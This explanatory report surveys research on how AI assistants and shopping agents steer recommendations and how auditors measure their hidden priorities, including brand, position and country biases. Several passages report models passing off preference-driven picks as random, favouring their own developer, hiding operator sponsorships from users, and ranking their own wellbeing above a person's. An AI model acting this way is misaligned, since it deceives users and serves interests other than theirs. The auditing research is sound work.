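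The researchers offered a third group $10 to switch to Bing for two days, then gave them no further instructions. Bing's share in this group settled at about 40%, well above its share among people who had used it for longer but then had to choose a search engine. Asked why they still used Bing, 38% of people in the third group said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort. The researchers estimate that about a third of users never reconsider their search engine, and that the cost of changing the setting is less than a cent.

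So Google's position depends a good deal on people never trying Bing. The economists' model predicts that a screen asking Chrome users to choose a search engine would raise Bing's market share by only 1.3 percentage points, which fits the small effect of the choice screen on Android phones in Europe. Making Bing the default everywhere would raise its share by 39 points but cost users $73 each per year, because many who strongly prefer Google would not switch back. A better option in the model is to start everyone on Bing and ask them to choose later. The participants were paid survey takers on desktop computers, so the exact figures may not hold for phones. Three of the five economists had worked at Microsoft Research, and another has done litigation consulting for Google.

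### What an engagement-ranked feed amplifies

Social media companies earn most of their money from advertising. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) explains that this gives them a reason to show people whatever keeps them on the platform. Their algorithms predict what each user will click on, reply to or linger over, and rank posts by those predictions, treating engagement as evidence of what people want.

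Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested that assumption with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

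Tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the other political side, by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Users liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall (0.06 standard deviations) but liked its political tweets less (−0.18). Twitter's own tests had shown that the algorithm kept people on the platform longer, so time spent was a poor guide to whether they valued the political tweets.

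Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the tweets each person said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, but the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side and hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. This feed could draw on only about 20 tweets per person, half of them already chosen by the algorithm, so a platform with millions of posts might do better.

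The lasting effects are less certain. Users felt worse about their political opponents right after reading tweets the algorithm selected, but Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on political hostility when they changed Facebook and Instagram users' feeds for up to three months. Neither experiment could measure how people's posts change once they learn what the algorithm favors.

### What carries over to assistants

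In the examination model, a search engine mainly controls whether people look at an item, and the item's own page has to attract them. An assistant has much more control over both whether people look and whether they are attracted, because it picks the shortlist and writes the description of each item.

This could strengthen the effect of a recommendation, because Expedia's customers in the hotel experiment stopped relying on rank once they opened a hotel's page. Someone who accepts an assistant's reasons for choosing a shoe may never open the shoe's page, and so may never judge the shoe for themselves. Problems are also harder to notice in an assistant's answer. The German students spent 37.6 seconds on a reversed page, compared with 16.5 seconds on a normal one, because irrelevant links at the top look odd, but a list of three plausible shoes looks normal even if a better one is missing.

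The order of items within a short answer probably matters less than the order of ten links, since people can easily read the whole answer. The experiment by Draws and colleagues is consistent with this, because what people read seemed to affect them more than its position. Order can still matter before anyone sees the answer, because language models also have position biases when they choose from a list. An operator can also place a sponsored product beside an answer as well as inside it.

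The music experiment's result may apply to AI assistants on a larger scale. Its eight worlds produced different winners, whereas one assistant with a billion users is closer to a single world. If it happens to favor a shoe, more people buy and review that shoe, and assistants then retrieve or learn from those reviews. This loop is slower than a download counter, and its strength for assistants is unknown, but it could spread an arbitrary early lead across a whole market.

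The Twitter results apply less directly to assistants, which answer questions rather than fill a feed. Developers also train assistants partly on people's ratings of answers, which are closer to what people say they want than to what they linger over. That should make assistants less likely to favor angry content. But it could also repeat the weakness of the third Twitter feed, which was calmer partly because it showed people less from the other side.

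Follow-up questions are the main reason to expect a weaker effect. A user who asks "Is there anything cheaper?" or "Why not the other brand?" can immediately find a shoe the assistant left out. Asking is much easier than searching through page four of Google, and it lets users challenge the assistant's reasons. But the user has to be the one asking. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people became more likely to accept faulty answers when the assistant asked the questions.

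The search-engine experiment suggests that many users will not ask for more options. Bing was always available, but most Google users did not want to try it because they already believed it was worse. A person who believes an assistant has named the three best shoes has just as little reason to ask for a fourth. Poor results may not drive people away either. Google users who tried Bing with its results in reverse order rated it lower than those who saw the normal order, but the share who stayed with Bing was only 3.4 percentage points lower, which was not a statistically significant difference.

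## How to measure the priorities an assistant reveals

Researchers could test search engines by reversing the order of results and watching what people did. An assistant has no fixed page of results to reverse, so researchers studying its influence must first find out what it tends to recommend. Asking it directly is unreliable. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) notes that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people to another's and still favor one when it has to choose.

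Audits infer an assistant's priorities from its choices. An auditor asks the assistant a planned set of questions and works out from the answers how much weight it gives to price, fame or some other feature. That weight is a revealed priority. The idea comes from economics, where Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to infer people's preferences from what they buy. Auditors face a trade-off, because the more closely a test resembles ordinary use, the harder it is to tell which feature caused a recommendation.

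### Asking open questions many times

The most realistic way to audit an assistant is to ask it the questions users ask and count the names in its answers. The difficulty is turning paragraphs of advice into something countable. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a complete procedure for this, called ChoiceEval.

The researchers started with nine kinds of user, such as budget-conscious and health-focused, based on a marketing scheme that groups consumers by values and lifestyle. GPT-4o adapted each kind of user to each of ten topics and wrote 23 questions for every pairing, or 2,070 in all, which the researchers checked by hand. In March 2025 they put every question to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, opening a new chat each time so that earlier questions could not affect the answer.

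GPT-4o then read each answer five separate times and listed five recommendations per reading. The five names with the most votes became that answer's choice set. If an answer about punctual airlines recommends Delta and mentions another carrier only in passing, Delta gets five votes, while the other carrier might get two and be left out. A person merged duplicates such as "Paris" and "Paris, France". A reviewer checked fifteen questions per topic and agreed with every choice set.

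The main measure is the inclusion rate, the share of a topic's questions for which a name appears in the choice set. Samsung's rate for smartphones was 97.1% with GPT-4o, and Marriott's for hotel chains was 77.2%. In the exposure formula, the inclusion rate counts every question equally and gives each of the five places a weight of 1. The rate also depends on how often an assistant recommends anything. GPT-4o made direct recommendations 97.5% of the time and Gemini 73%.

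To compare regions, ChoiceEval uses a log ratio:

log ratio = ln[(recommendations from region A + 0.5) / (recommendations from region B + 0.5)]

A score of zero means equal numbers of recommendations for the two regions. For running shoes, GPT-4o's average score for the United States against Europe was 1.48, or about 4.4 American recommendations for each European one. For laptops it was 4.96, or about 143 to one, but that ratio is unreliable. When one region has almost no recommendations, the result depends largely on the 0.5 added to each count to prevent division by zero. For example, 70 American laptops and no European ones give a ratio of 141 to one, but adding 0.05 instead would give 1,401 to one.

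An inclusion rate shows what an assistant tends to name but not why. An assistant may name Samsung often because it is a good answer to most questions about phones. Rienecker and colleagues therefore compared some results with outside benchmarks. Five of the top ten universities in the QS ranking for 2025 were European and four were American, yet the models' top tens were mostly American. The comparison for weekend trips is weaker. Nine of the cities in GPT-4o's top ten were American, while none of the ten cities most visited by international travelers is American. But people choose weekend trips differently from international ones, and a question in English gives a model some reason to assume an American is asking. GPT-4o also wrote the questions, so any American slant in them would have affected all three models.

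### Changing one feature at a time

An auditor can isolate the reward for a feature by sending two versions of a question that differ only in that feature, repeating each many times, and comparing the answers. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) built a set of such tests in *Value Leakage*. In one, a user who is thinking of investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, its maker, than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no such difference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

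Another of their tests comes close to measuring a default. The researchers asked models how much they liked various leisure activities. In separate conversations, they asked the same models to pick at random between two activities for a user who wanted a tiebreaker. GPT models, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked the activities they had rated highly, even when they had a clock they could have used to choose randomly. Most answers presented the pick as random, so the user would have had no reason to doubt it.

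A difference between the two versions is good evidence that the feature matters. Finding no difference is harder to interpret, as Betley and colleagues point out, because a model may be impartial or may just have no preference about which company the user invests in. They also developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the results are a poor basis for ranking companies.

Changing one feature of a product can also change what the model can infer about its other features. If an auditor replaces an unknown shoe brand with Nike, the model sees a more familiar name, but it can also use what it has learned about how long Nike shoes last. Only giving both shoes the same detailed description comes close to separating the effect of familiarity from the effect of that knowledge.

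### Choice experiments and the price of a name

A paired question measures one effect. A choice experiment varies several features at once and estimates a weight for each, which lets an auditor express them all in dollars. The usual tool is the logit model. It gives each product a score, V, and converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

V = −0.02 × price in dollars + 0.6 × known brand

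P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

"Known brand" is 1 for a well-known name and 0 otherwise. With these invented weights, a well-known name adds as much to the score as a $30 discount, since 0.6 / 0.02 = 30. The table shows how often the assistant picks the known brand over an otherwise equal product as the known brand's price rises.

| Extra price of the known brand | Difference in score | Known brand's share of choices |
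|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.6 | 65% |
| $15 | 0.3 | 57% |
| $30 | 0 | 50% |
| $60 | −0.6 | 35% |

The dollar value and the share of choices measure different things. If both weights doubled, to −0.04 and 1.2, the name would still be worth $30, but the assistant would choose the option with the name 77% of the time when prices were equal, because its decisions would be less random.

The reward also depends on how many products compete. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a recommendation and each answer names one product. With two otherwise equal products, becoming a known brand raises a product's recommendations from 500 to about 646. With ten, it raises them from 100 to about 168. The reward falls from about 146 extra recommendations to about 68, even though the weight is 0.6 in both cases.

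In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind with rooms in a Hong Kong hotel. The rooms cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200 a night and differed in six other features. Each model chose between two rooms 240 times on behalf of a user it knew nothing about. This table gives the value in Hong Kong dollars that the choices implied for three of the features, beside a 2015 study's estimates for human guests.

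| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Human guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |
| Harbor view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |

All three models gave club access and cancellation more weight than the guests did, and the view less. The guests' weights are a basis for comparison rather than a correct answer, since a cautious traveler may value cancellation highly. Even so, a user who cares about views would do badly by delegating this choice to any of them.

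The estimates changed considerably with the wording. When Reusens and colleagues removed a phrase about breakfast and evening cocktails, the value of club access fell by almost half for every model. Breakfast is worth money, so part of that fall may be reasonable. When they added a passage about famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets to the description of the harbor view, Gemini's value for the view nearly doubled and the other two models' values more than quadrupled, which is harder to defend.

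Information about the user had even larger effects. When told that a company was paying and wanted the user to be as comfortable as possible, Gemini made choices that implied a value of HK$92,562 a night for club access, almost 29 times the price of the most expensive room. A feature's dollar value is its weight divided by the weight on price, so it becomes absurdly large when price hardly matters. Another prompt described the user as a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible, a stronger preference than most real students would express. Gemini then always chose the cheaper room, so the experiment could not measure any other weight.

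Some of these shifts are what a user would want. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports that models chose the premium product 248% more often when the user was buying a special treat than when it was a normal purchase. Paying with a gift card instead of a checking account raised premium choices by 36%. An assistant that ignored the word "treat" would serve the user worse. A weight from a choice experiment therefore describes an assistant in a particular situation, and an auditor who leaves the situation out has measured only one of many defaults.

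The design also gives the model two complete product descriptions, whereas an assistant usually has to think of the products or find them first. A brand could win 65% of these comparisons and still sell nothing because assistants never shortlist it.

### Forced trade-offs between outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues used choices to study much broader priorities. They gave 23 language models pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as saving a child from a terminal illness or keeping an AI model's weights from permanent deletion. The model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times and presented the outcomes in both orders, then fitted a utility to each outcome:

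P(x chosen over y) = Φ[(μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)]

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of an outcome's utility, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If one set of utilities predicts most of the choices, the preferences are coherent. Larger models had more coherent preferences, and the largest made circular choices (x over y, y over z, but z over x) less than 1% of the time.

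The best-known results are exchange rates. For each kind of good, such as lives saved in a given country, the researchers fitted a curve, U(N) = a ln(N) + b, where N is the quantity. They then calculated the quantities at which two goods have equal utility. By this measure, one Japanese life had roughly the same utility for GPT-4o as ten American lives, and one atheist life roughly the same as ten Christian lives. GPT-4o's own wellbeing also ranked above that of a middle-class American.

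Because of the logarithm, a moderate preference in the choices can produce a dramatic ratio. If two goods have the same a, their exchange rate is e raised to the power of the difference in b divided by a. With a equal to 1, a difference of 0.7 gives two lives for one, 2.3 gives ten for one, and 4.6 gives a hundred for one.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether a model's preference among countries depends on the answer format. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a scale. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model favored some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. When the scale had a fifth option, "no preference", it chose that for every pair.

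Khan and colleagues found similar instability when they gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and reversed the answer options or asked for a number instead of words. The answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between the human answers of 15 countries. Two auditors using different formats could therefore conclude that the same model's opinions resemble those of different countries.

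Mazeika and colleagues had found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same across seven languages, different phrasings and different labels for the options. All of these checks required the model to choose, so they do not conflict with Khan's result. GPT-4o may lean consistently when it has to choose but may express no preference when that is an option.

Whether to offer a neutral option depends on what the auditor wants to know. The results with that option are strong evidence against claiming that GPT-4o believes some lives are worth less than others. They are much less reassuring about recommendations. A forced choice is often the realistic test of defaults, because a user who asks for one pair of running shoes expects a name, and "no preference" would be useless. A buyer who is indifferent between two brands but always picks the same one still sends all their money to one company.

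Coherent rankings may still not carry over to other behavior. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the ranking exercise with seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing. They then gave the models writing tasks framed as a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who could not see the prize preferred the entry for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Entries written after a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models were able to write better.

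That is good evidence against treating a ranking as a motive, but weaker evidence about recommendations, which are themselves choices. Zhou and Ackerman cite research by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations, though effects on task performance were mixed or absent. In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues found that models made more effort to complete a money transfer when they favored the recipient. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that preferences estimated from standard questionnaires put more weight on a partner's payoff and on the environment than those estimated from choices in strategic games. An auditor studying shopping advice should therefore test that advice directly rather than infer it from a model's answers about saving lives.

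### Reading real conversations

All these audits use questions that researchers or models wrote. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) instead used real conversations, sampling 700,000 anonymized ones with Claude from one week in February 2025. A language model picked out the 308,210 in which the answer needed significant interpretation, and Claude then labeled the values in each. The study defined a value as any normative consideration that guides how a model chooses a response. If a user complained that a job didn't suit them and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency".

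The resulting catalog contained 3,307 values. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, "professionalism" in 22.9% and "transparency" in 17.4%. Many other values depended on the subject, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3% of conversations. Human reviewers judged the labels accurate 98.8% of the time.

This method captures the real mix of questions, which no other design does. But it has no second version of each conversation for comparison. Suppose Claude recommends a campsite over a resort for a family reunion, and the label is "affordability". The label doesn't show whether Claude would have chosen the resort if both cost the same. Labels such as "helpfulness" are also too broad to show which campsite gains. Anthropic's researchers used one of the company's models to label its own models' conversations, so a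 habit that Claude treats as normal might not get a label.

Even so, broad labels can pick up patterns that a brand count would miss because no company gains a sale from them. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), which uses everyday dilemmas, warns that advice favoring exploration and autonomy over care and connection could gradually change how people make personal decisions, such as whether to take a job abroad or stay near their parents.

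### Where audits go wrong

An assistant's answers vary so much that a single one is almost worthless as evidence. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* describes a 2,961-run experiment by the research firm SparkToro. When the firm repeated a question, the chance that ChatGPT or Google's AI search would return the same list of brands was less than 1 in 100, and the chance that the list would also be in the same order was less than 1 in 1,000.

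This seems to contradict ChoiceEval, which found that models had stable preferences. Rienecker and colleagues repeated their 207 laptop questions five times, and the brand rankings from any two rounds correlated at 0.95 or higher. Both results can be true because frequencies over many answers become stable even when each answer is different. If a brand's true rate of appearance is 70%, 20 runs will usually give a figure within 20 percentage points of that, 100 runs within 9, and 1,000 runs within 3. But repeating one question, even a thousand times, doesn't show an auditor how the assistant answers the other questions people ask.

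The order of the options also affects which one a model picks. In the hotel experiment, Llama's bias toward option A was strong enough for it to choose A about 88% of the time between identical rooms. Some smaller models picked the first option regardless of what it was, so Reusens and colleagues dropped them. Auditors usually correct for position bias by presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the results. Mazeika and colleagues argue that when a model has to choose, always answering "A" indicates indifference, which averaging correctly records as 50%. But a real user's assistant is given the options in only one order, so position bias still affects its recommendations even after averaging has removed it from the estimate of its priorities.

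Models also change while keeping the same name. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated Wu and colleagues' study of assistants whose operators tell them to favor a sponsor. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of trials, while the original results implied 71%. Maier and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that OpenAI had updated the model in between. ChoiceEval's figures date from March 2025 and cover models that most people no longer use.

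Many audits use software to query a model directly through its programming interface. A consumer app may add a system prompt, web search, memory of past conversations and the user's location, and any of these can alter a shortlist. SparkToro's study left open whether the interface and the app behave alike, according to Search Engine Land. An audit through the interface is easier to control and repeat, but only a test in the app measures what its users see.

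The least visible errors come from automated judges. Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so researchers often have a second language model classify them. Maier and colleagues followed the published description of the earlier study and ran into three errors, none of which stopped the program or produced a warning:

- They limited the judge's output to 64 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. One judge spent all 64 on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, so the program recorded every answer as "unclear". The measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, when it should have been about 65%.
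- Several models put their answer in a different data field from the one the program read. The program saved an empty reply, and the judge never saw the real one.
- The judge could read the models' private reasoning, which repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt. It took this as telling the user about the sponsorship. The measured rate of concealment was 3%, compared with about 96% in the original study.

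The first error alone would lead someone to conclude that assistants mostly ignore sponsors, and the third alone that assistants are admirably open about them.

Judge models can disagree even when they work properly. Three judges read the same 1,000 replies and put the rate of sponsored recommendations at 47%, 65% and 71%. Taking a majority vote, as ChoiceEval does with its five readings, protects against random errors but not against an error that one model makes every time. With a 64-token limit, for example, all five readings could come back empty and therefore agree. Using different models as judges helps, and so does reading a sample of the answers alongside their labels. Maier and colleagues also kept every reply, so others can reclassify them even though the original model may no longer exist.

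### When a weight deserves to be called a value

A weight of 0.6 on a known brand summarizes an assistant's choices. Calling that weight a value implies something more, and researchers disagree about how much more. Huang and colleagues count any normative consideration that guides a response as a value. Betley and colleagues reserve the word for preferences that reflect general, non-arbitrary principles, such as a preference for good outcomes for the world or for supporting a particular company. They add that a model may act on such a preference in some settings but not others.

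The stricter usage seems better, because people who read that a model has a "value" will expect it to predict the model's behavior in untested situations. A weight that flips when the options change places, or that appears in only one format, cannot support such predictions. Llama's lean toward option A is therefore a habit rather than a value. GPT-4o's exchange rates between nationalities are a doubtful case, because the lean behind them appears in two forced-choice formats but disappears when the model can express indifference.

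There is better evidence that Claude's lean toward Anthropic is a priority, because Betley and colleagues found it in investment questions, advice about job offers, forecasts about AI and the grading of other models' work. The weight an assistant gives a brand name would need similar support. It should persist after rewording and a change of order, apply to hotels as well as shoes, and remain when the descriptions already contain everything the name might imply.

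Even a preference that meets this standard may be easy to override. When Betley and colleagues told Anthropic's coding agent to grade fairly, its bias disappeared, though the same instruction did not work on OpenAI's agent. A user who does not suspect a bias has no reason to give that instruction.

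## Product recommendations and the advantage of known brands

Popularity bias means recommending well-known items more often than less known ones. The term describes an outcome, which could have an innocent cause, since the well-known items might be better. Familiarity bias refers to a specific cause, where the model ranks an item higher because its name is familiar to the model, even when the model has the same description of both items.

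Popularity bias and familiarity bias need different tests. Counting the names in answers to open questions can reveal popularity bias. A test for familiarity bias gives the model a fixed set of product pages and changes only a name, so it doesn't show whether the assistant would have found the page itself. An assistant that never finds a small shoemaker's page, but judges it fairly when given it, has popularity bias without familiarity bias.

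### Which brands come up in Italy

Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, ran both tests. For the first, they put 80 questions in Italian to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar on October 14, 2026. The questions, such as which motorbike liability insurance to choose, came from real Google searches that named no brand and covered insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty. They asked each question on its own and after each of three short buyer descriptions, with web search on and off, and repeated each combination ten times, which produced 19,200 answers (80 questions × 4 versions × 2 search settings × 10 repeats × 3 models).

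The study covered the 1,176 brands that at least one engine had mentioned five times or more, and measured popularity by how often people in Italy search Google for the brand's name. The least popular fifth of brands appeared in less than 1% of answers on average, and the most popular fifth in 1.2% to 5.3%, depending on the engine. With web search on, the engines mentioned and cited brands in the top fifth 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. The true gap is probably wider, because these figures leave out small brands that no engine named.

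Turning on web search made no overall difference to the advantage of popular brands, even though it lets an engine read about companies that barely appear in its training text. A brand with ten times as many Google searches got 0.87 more mentions per 100 answers with web search off and 0.89 more with it on. The effect varied, however. In GPT's answers, the advantage of popular insurers roughly doubled with search on, from 0.71 to 1.52, while that of popular travel brands fell from 0.70 to 0.54. Gemini searched in only 44% of the conversations where it could have, and popular brands had a smaller advantage when it did. But Gemini controlled when it searched, so those conversations may have involved different kinds of questions.

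Search fails to help partly because the model writes the search queries. Of the most popular travel brands that GPT mentioned, 45% were already in its first search, before it had read any results, compared with 7% of the least popular. A search for a tour operator by name will find pages about it. This cannot be the whole explanation, since in insurance the figures were only 8% and 1%. Nearly all the brands that GPT and Perplexity mentioned also appeared in the pages they retrieved, so the web probably gives popular brands an advantage too.

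Describing the buyer somewhat reduced the bias toward known brands. Without a description, brands with ten times as many Google searches got 0.98 more mentions per 100 answers. With a description, the difference fell to between 0.80 and 0.89, and the drop was statistically significant for two of the three descriptions. Monaco and colleagues suggest that a stated budget and situation lead the engine to match brands to the buyer instead of listing the best-known names.

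### Famous brands that assistants leave out

*Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* starts from a list of competing brands, drawn mainly from market data, so it can also show which brands the models leave out. The researchers asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to recommend a cordless drill, a hiking jacket, a coffee maker, cat food and a boat cruise. Each model answered each request 40 times with web search off, naming up to five brands each time, for a total of 1,200 lists.

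They scored each brand in two ways. Brand recommendation probability, or BRP@k, is the share of lists in which the brand appears among the first k names. Mean reciprocal rank also counts how high it appears:

MRR = (1/n) × Σ 1/r

In this formula, n is the number of lists, r is the brand's place in each list, and a list without the brand adds zero. Suppose one brand comes first in half the lists and is absent from the rest, while another comes third in every list. The first has a BRP@5 of 50% and an MRR of 0.5, and the second has a BRP@5 of 100% and an MRR of 0.33. Which brand does better depends on how much attention people give to third place.

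For cordless drills, DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi appeared in every top-five list (a BRP@5 of 100%), so Craftsman and Black+Decker, both large and long-established brands, never appeared. L.L.Bean and Eddie Bauer never appeared among hiking jackets either. The paper therefore finds little evidence of popularity bias, measuring popularity by salience, a market-research score for how readily consumers think of a brand. Disney Cruise Line has a salience score of 111 but was almost never recommended, while Viking scores 70 and appeared in every list.

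Most of the apparent contradiction with the Italian results comes from the choice of measure. The paper also tested five other signs of a brand's visibility: advertising, news coverage, online conversation, Wikipedia views and Google searches. Google searches predicted recommendations best, and Monaco and colleagues used them to define popularity. So both studies find that assistants favor brands people look up. A brand that most Americans could name can still lose to one that hobbyists search for and discuss, and the models did favor premium makers such as Milwaukee for drills and Arc'teryx for jackets.

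The models had information about the missing brands. When the researchers described realistic buyers, such as a teacher who needs a tough, affordable jacket for field trips, Craftsman appeared in 35% of drill lists and L.L.Bean in 5% of jacket lists. When they used language from the brands' own marketing, the figures rose to 81% and 89%. Few shoppers would phrase a request that way, so a brand can be well represented in a model and still get almost no exposure.

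### The same page under an invented name

For their second test, Monaco and colleagues took 24 of their Italian questions and collected five real product pages for each. They replaced the brand name, product names and web address on one page per question and left every other word unchanged. For example, an ASICS page for running shoes became a page from "Kervino", a company that does not exist. Four models then ranked the five pages, with web search off and the pages in varying order. The main experiment had 38,400 rankings.

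The page's average rank, where 1 is best, was 3.21 with its real product and brand names and 3.65 with invented ones. The invented product name accounted for 0.14 of the 0.44-place loss and the invented brand name for the other 0.30. By comparison, a page ranked 0.27 places better when the model saw it first than when it saw it last. Rewriting the page to be clearer or more authoritative, without changing its facts, moved it by only 0.02 places.

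The penalty for an invented name was no larger on pages where the models could identify the real brand from the rest of the text. To find those pages, the researchers removed all the names and asked the models to guess the brand. The models were right 38% of the time.

The researchers also put competitors' names on the page, for example replacing ASICS with Nike or the less popular Mizuno. The more popular competitor did not rank measurably higher than the less popular one, but even the less popular one ranked 0.19 places above the invented brand. Being known to the model therefore helps, while extra fame adds little or nothing. The test did not include truly obscure companies, because the engines had already recommended every "less known" brand.

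If Nike's name gives a product no more advantage than Mizuno's on an identical page, familiarity bias cannot explain why assistants recommended Nike more often in the first test. The gap between known brands must come from which brands reach the shortlist or from real differences between their products.

### Agents that buy from a page of listings

A shopping agent in an online store chooses from the listings the store gives it, so it does not have to remember any brands. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock store to find out what sways such an agent. They copied eight Amazon listings in each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, and displayed each set in two rows of four. The agent had to buy one of the eight products for a typical person with no stated requirements.

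The researchers created 500 versions of the page per category, randomly changing the order, prices, ratings, review counts and tags. They fitted a logit model to the agents' choices, and the table shows what the model's weights imply. The first two rows assume eight identical products, so an unbiased agent would choose each one 12.5% of the time. The other rows show what happens to a product that starts with a 10% chance of being chosen.

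| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best position | Top row, second column: 27% | Top row, first column: 37% | Top row, third column: 20% |
| Worst position | Bottom row, first column: 3% | Bottom row, third column: 4% | Bottom row, second column: 6% |
| With an "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| With a "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| With a rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

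All three models favored the top row but favored different columns, so no single spot on the page is best for every agent. Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced the effect, and it remained strong when the researchers replaced the page with a plain list of data. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. Sellers on the bottom row would have lost sales even though their products hadn't changed.

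The "Overall Pick" tag is an endorsement by the store. A seller who received it could raise the price by 92% with Claude, or 138% with Gemini, and still sell as much. That gives the store considerable power over agents that shop there. The penalty for a "Sponsored" tag is small by comparison. Even with that penalty, an advertiser who pays to move from the bottom row to the top gains with all three models, though only slightly with Gemini.

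The experiment did not isolate the effect of brand names, because the logit model gives each product a single weight that combines its brand with everything else about it. But it did show that established products also benefit from their reviews. Doubling the number of reviews allowed a seller to charge 17% to 37% more without losing sales. A new brand starts with no reviews, so it would be at a disadvantage even with an agent that did not recognize any brand. Being well known did not guarantee sales either, since none of the three models ever chose Amazon Basics in the stapler category.

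These models are now old, but Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues report the same pattern in a poster on a later version of the study, which covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. Position effects still differed between models, the "Sponsored" label still hurt products and the store's endorsement still helped them.

More computation before choosing may reduce the effect of a listing's position. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five models with data on human shoppers. The agents inspected more listings than people did and relied less on rank to decide which ones, though they tended to skip the middle of the list. Position affected their final choices mainly at low reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much a model works through before answering. Operators pay for additional computation, so cheap or free agents may keep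 more of the position bias.

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab ran more than 80,000 experiments with 17 shopping agents and found that listing order, ratings, prices and psychological nudges largely determined what the agents chose, while people were far less sensitive to all of these. The agents also treated a user's preferences, such as a tight budget, almost as fixed rules, so users can probably override much of this influence by stating what matters to them.

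### Brands from particular countries

*Global is Good, Local is Bad?* (Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim, 2024) found that GPT-4o and three small open models, when asked to match brands with good and bad qualities, linked bad qualities more with local brands than with global ones. The pattern generally held when the researchers replaced the names with the phrases "global brand" and "local brand". The models therefore seem to have a general association that doesn't depend on recognizing names, and it could disadvantage any small company that describes itself as local.

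Models may also favor brands from the country where their developer is based. In the audit, GPT-4o recommended about 4.4 American running shoes for every European one. Gemini also favored American brands, while the Chinese model DeepSeek was more balanced. Monaco and colleagues also cite an experiment by Betello and colleagues in which open models from the United States, Europe and China favored brands from their own regions when ranking products. If this pattern holds generally, brands from countries that build no widely used models don't get this advantage.

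Betello and colleagues found that stating the user's location can change the rankings. Part of known brands' advantage may therefore come from an assumption about where the user lives. That assumption can help a buyer in Ohio, who cares about shipping and returns, but it is less useful to a buyer in Nairobi.

### Whether popularity is a fair sign of quality

There is a reasonable case that assistants are not making a mistake when they favor known brands, although the word "bias" suggests that they are. Many brands are popular because customers were satisfied and came back. Established companies often have better quality control, and they have a reputation to lose. Monaco and colleagues accept that favoring known brands may match what most consumers expect.

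Their own fairness standard is "equal rank at equal content," meaning two pages that differ only in their names should rank the same. If they don't, the name caused the difference, rather than better specifications or writing. Using the name may still be reasonable, because sellers write their own product pages, and a name the model recognizes comes with outside evidence about whether a page is true.

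One of the test pages offered car insurance from Allianz Direct. The altered version offered the same cover in the same words from "Corvalia", an invented insurer. A sensible adviser would still be right to prefer the insurer with a record of paying claims.

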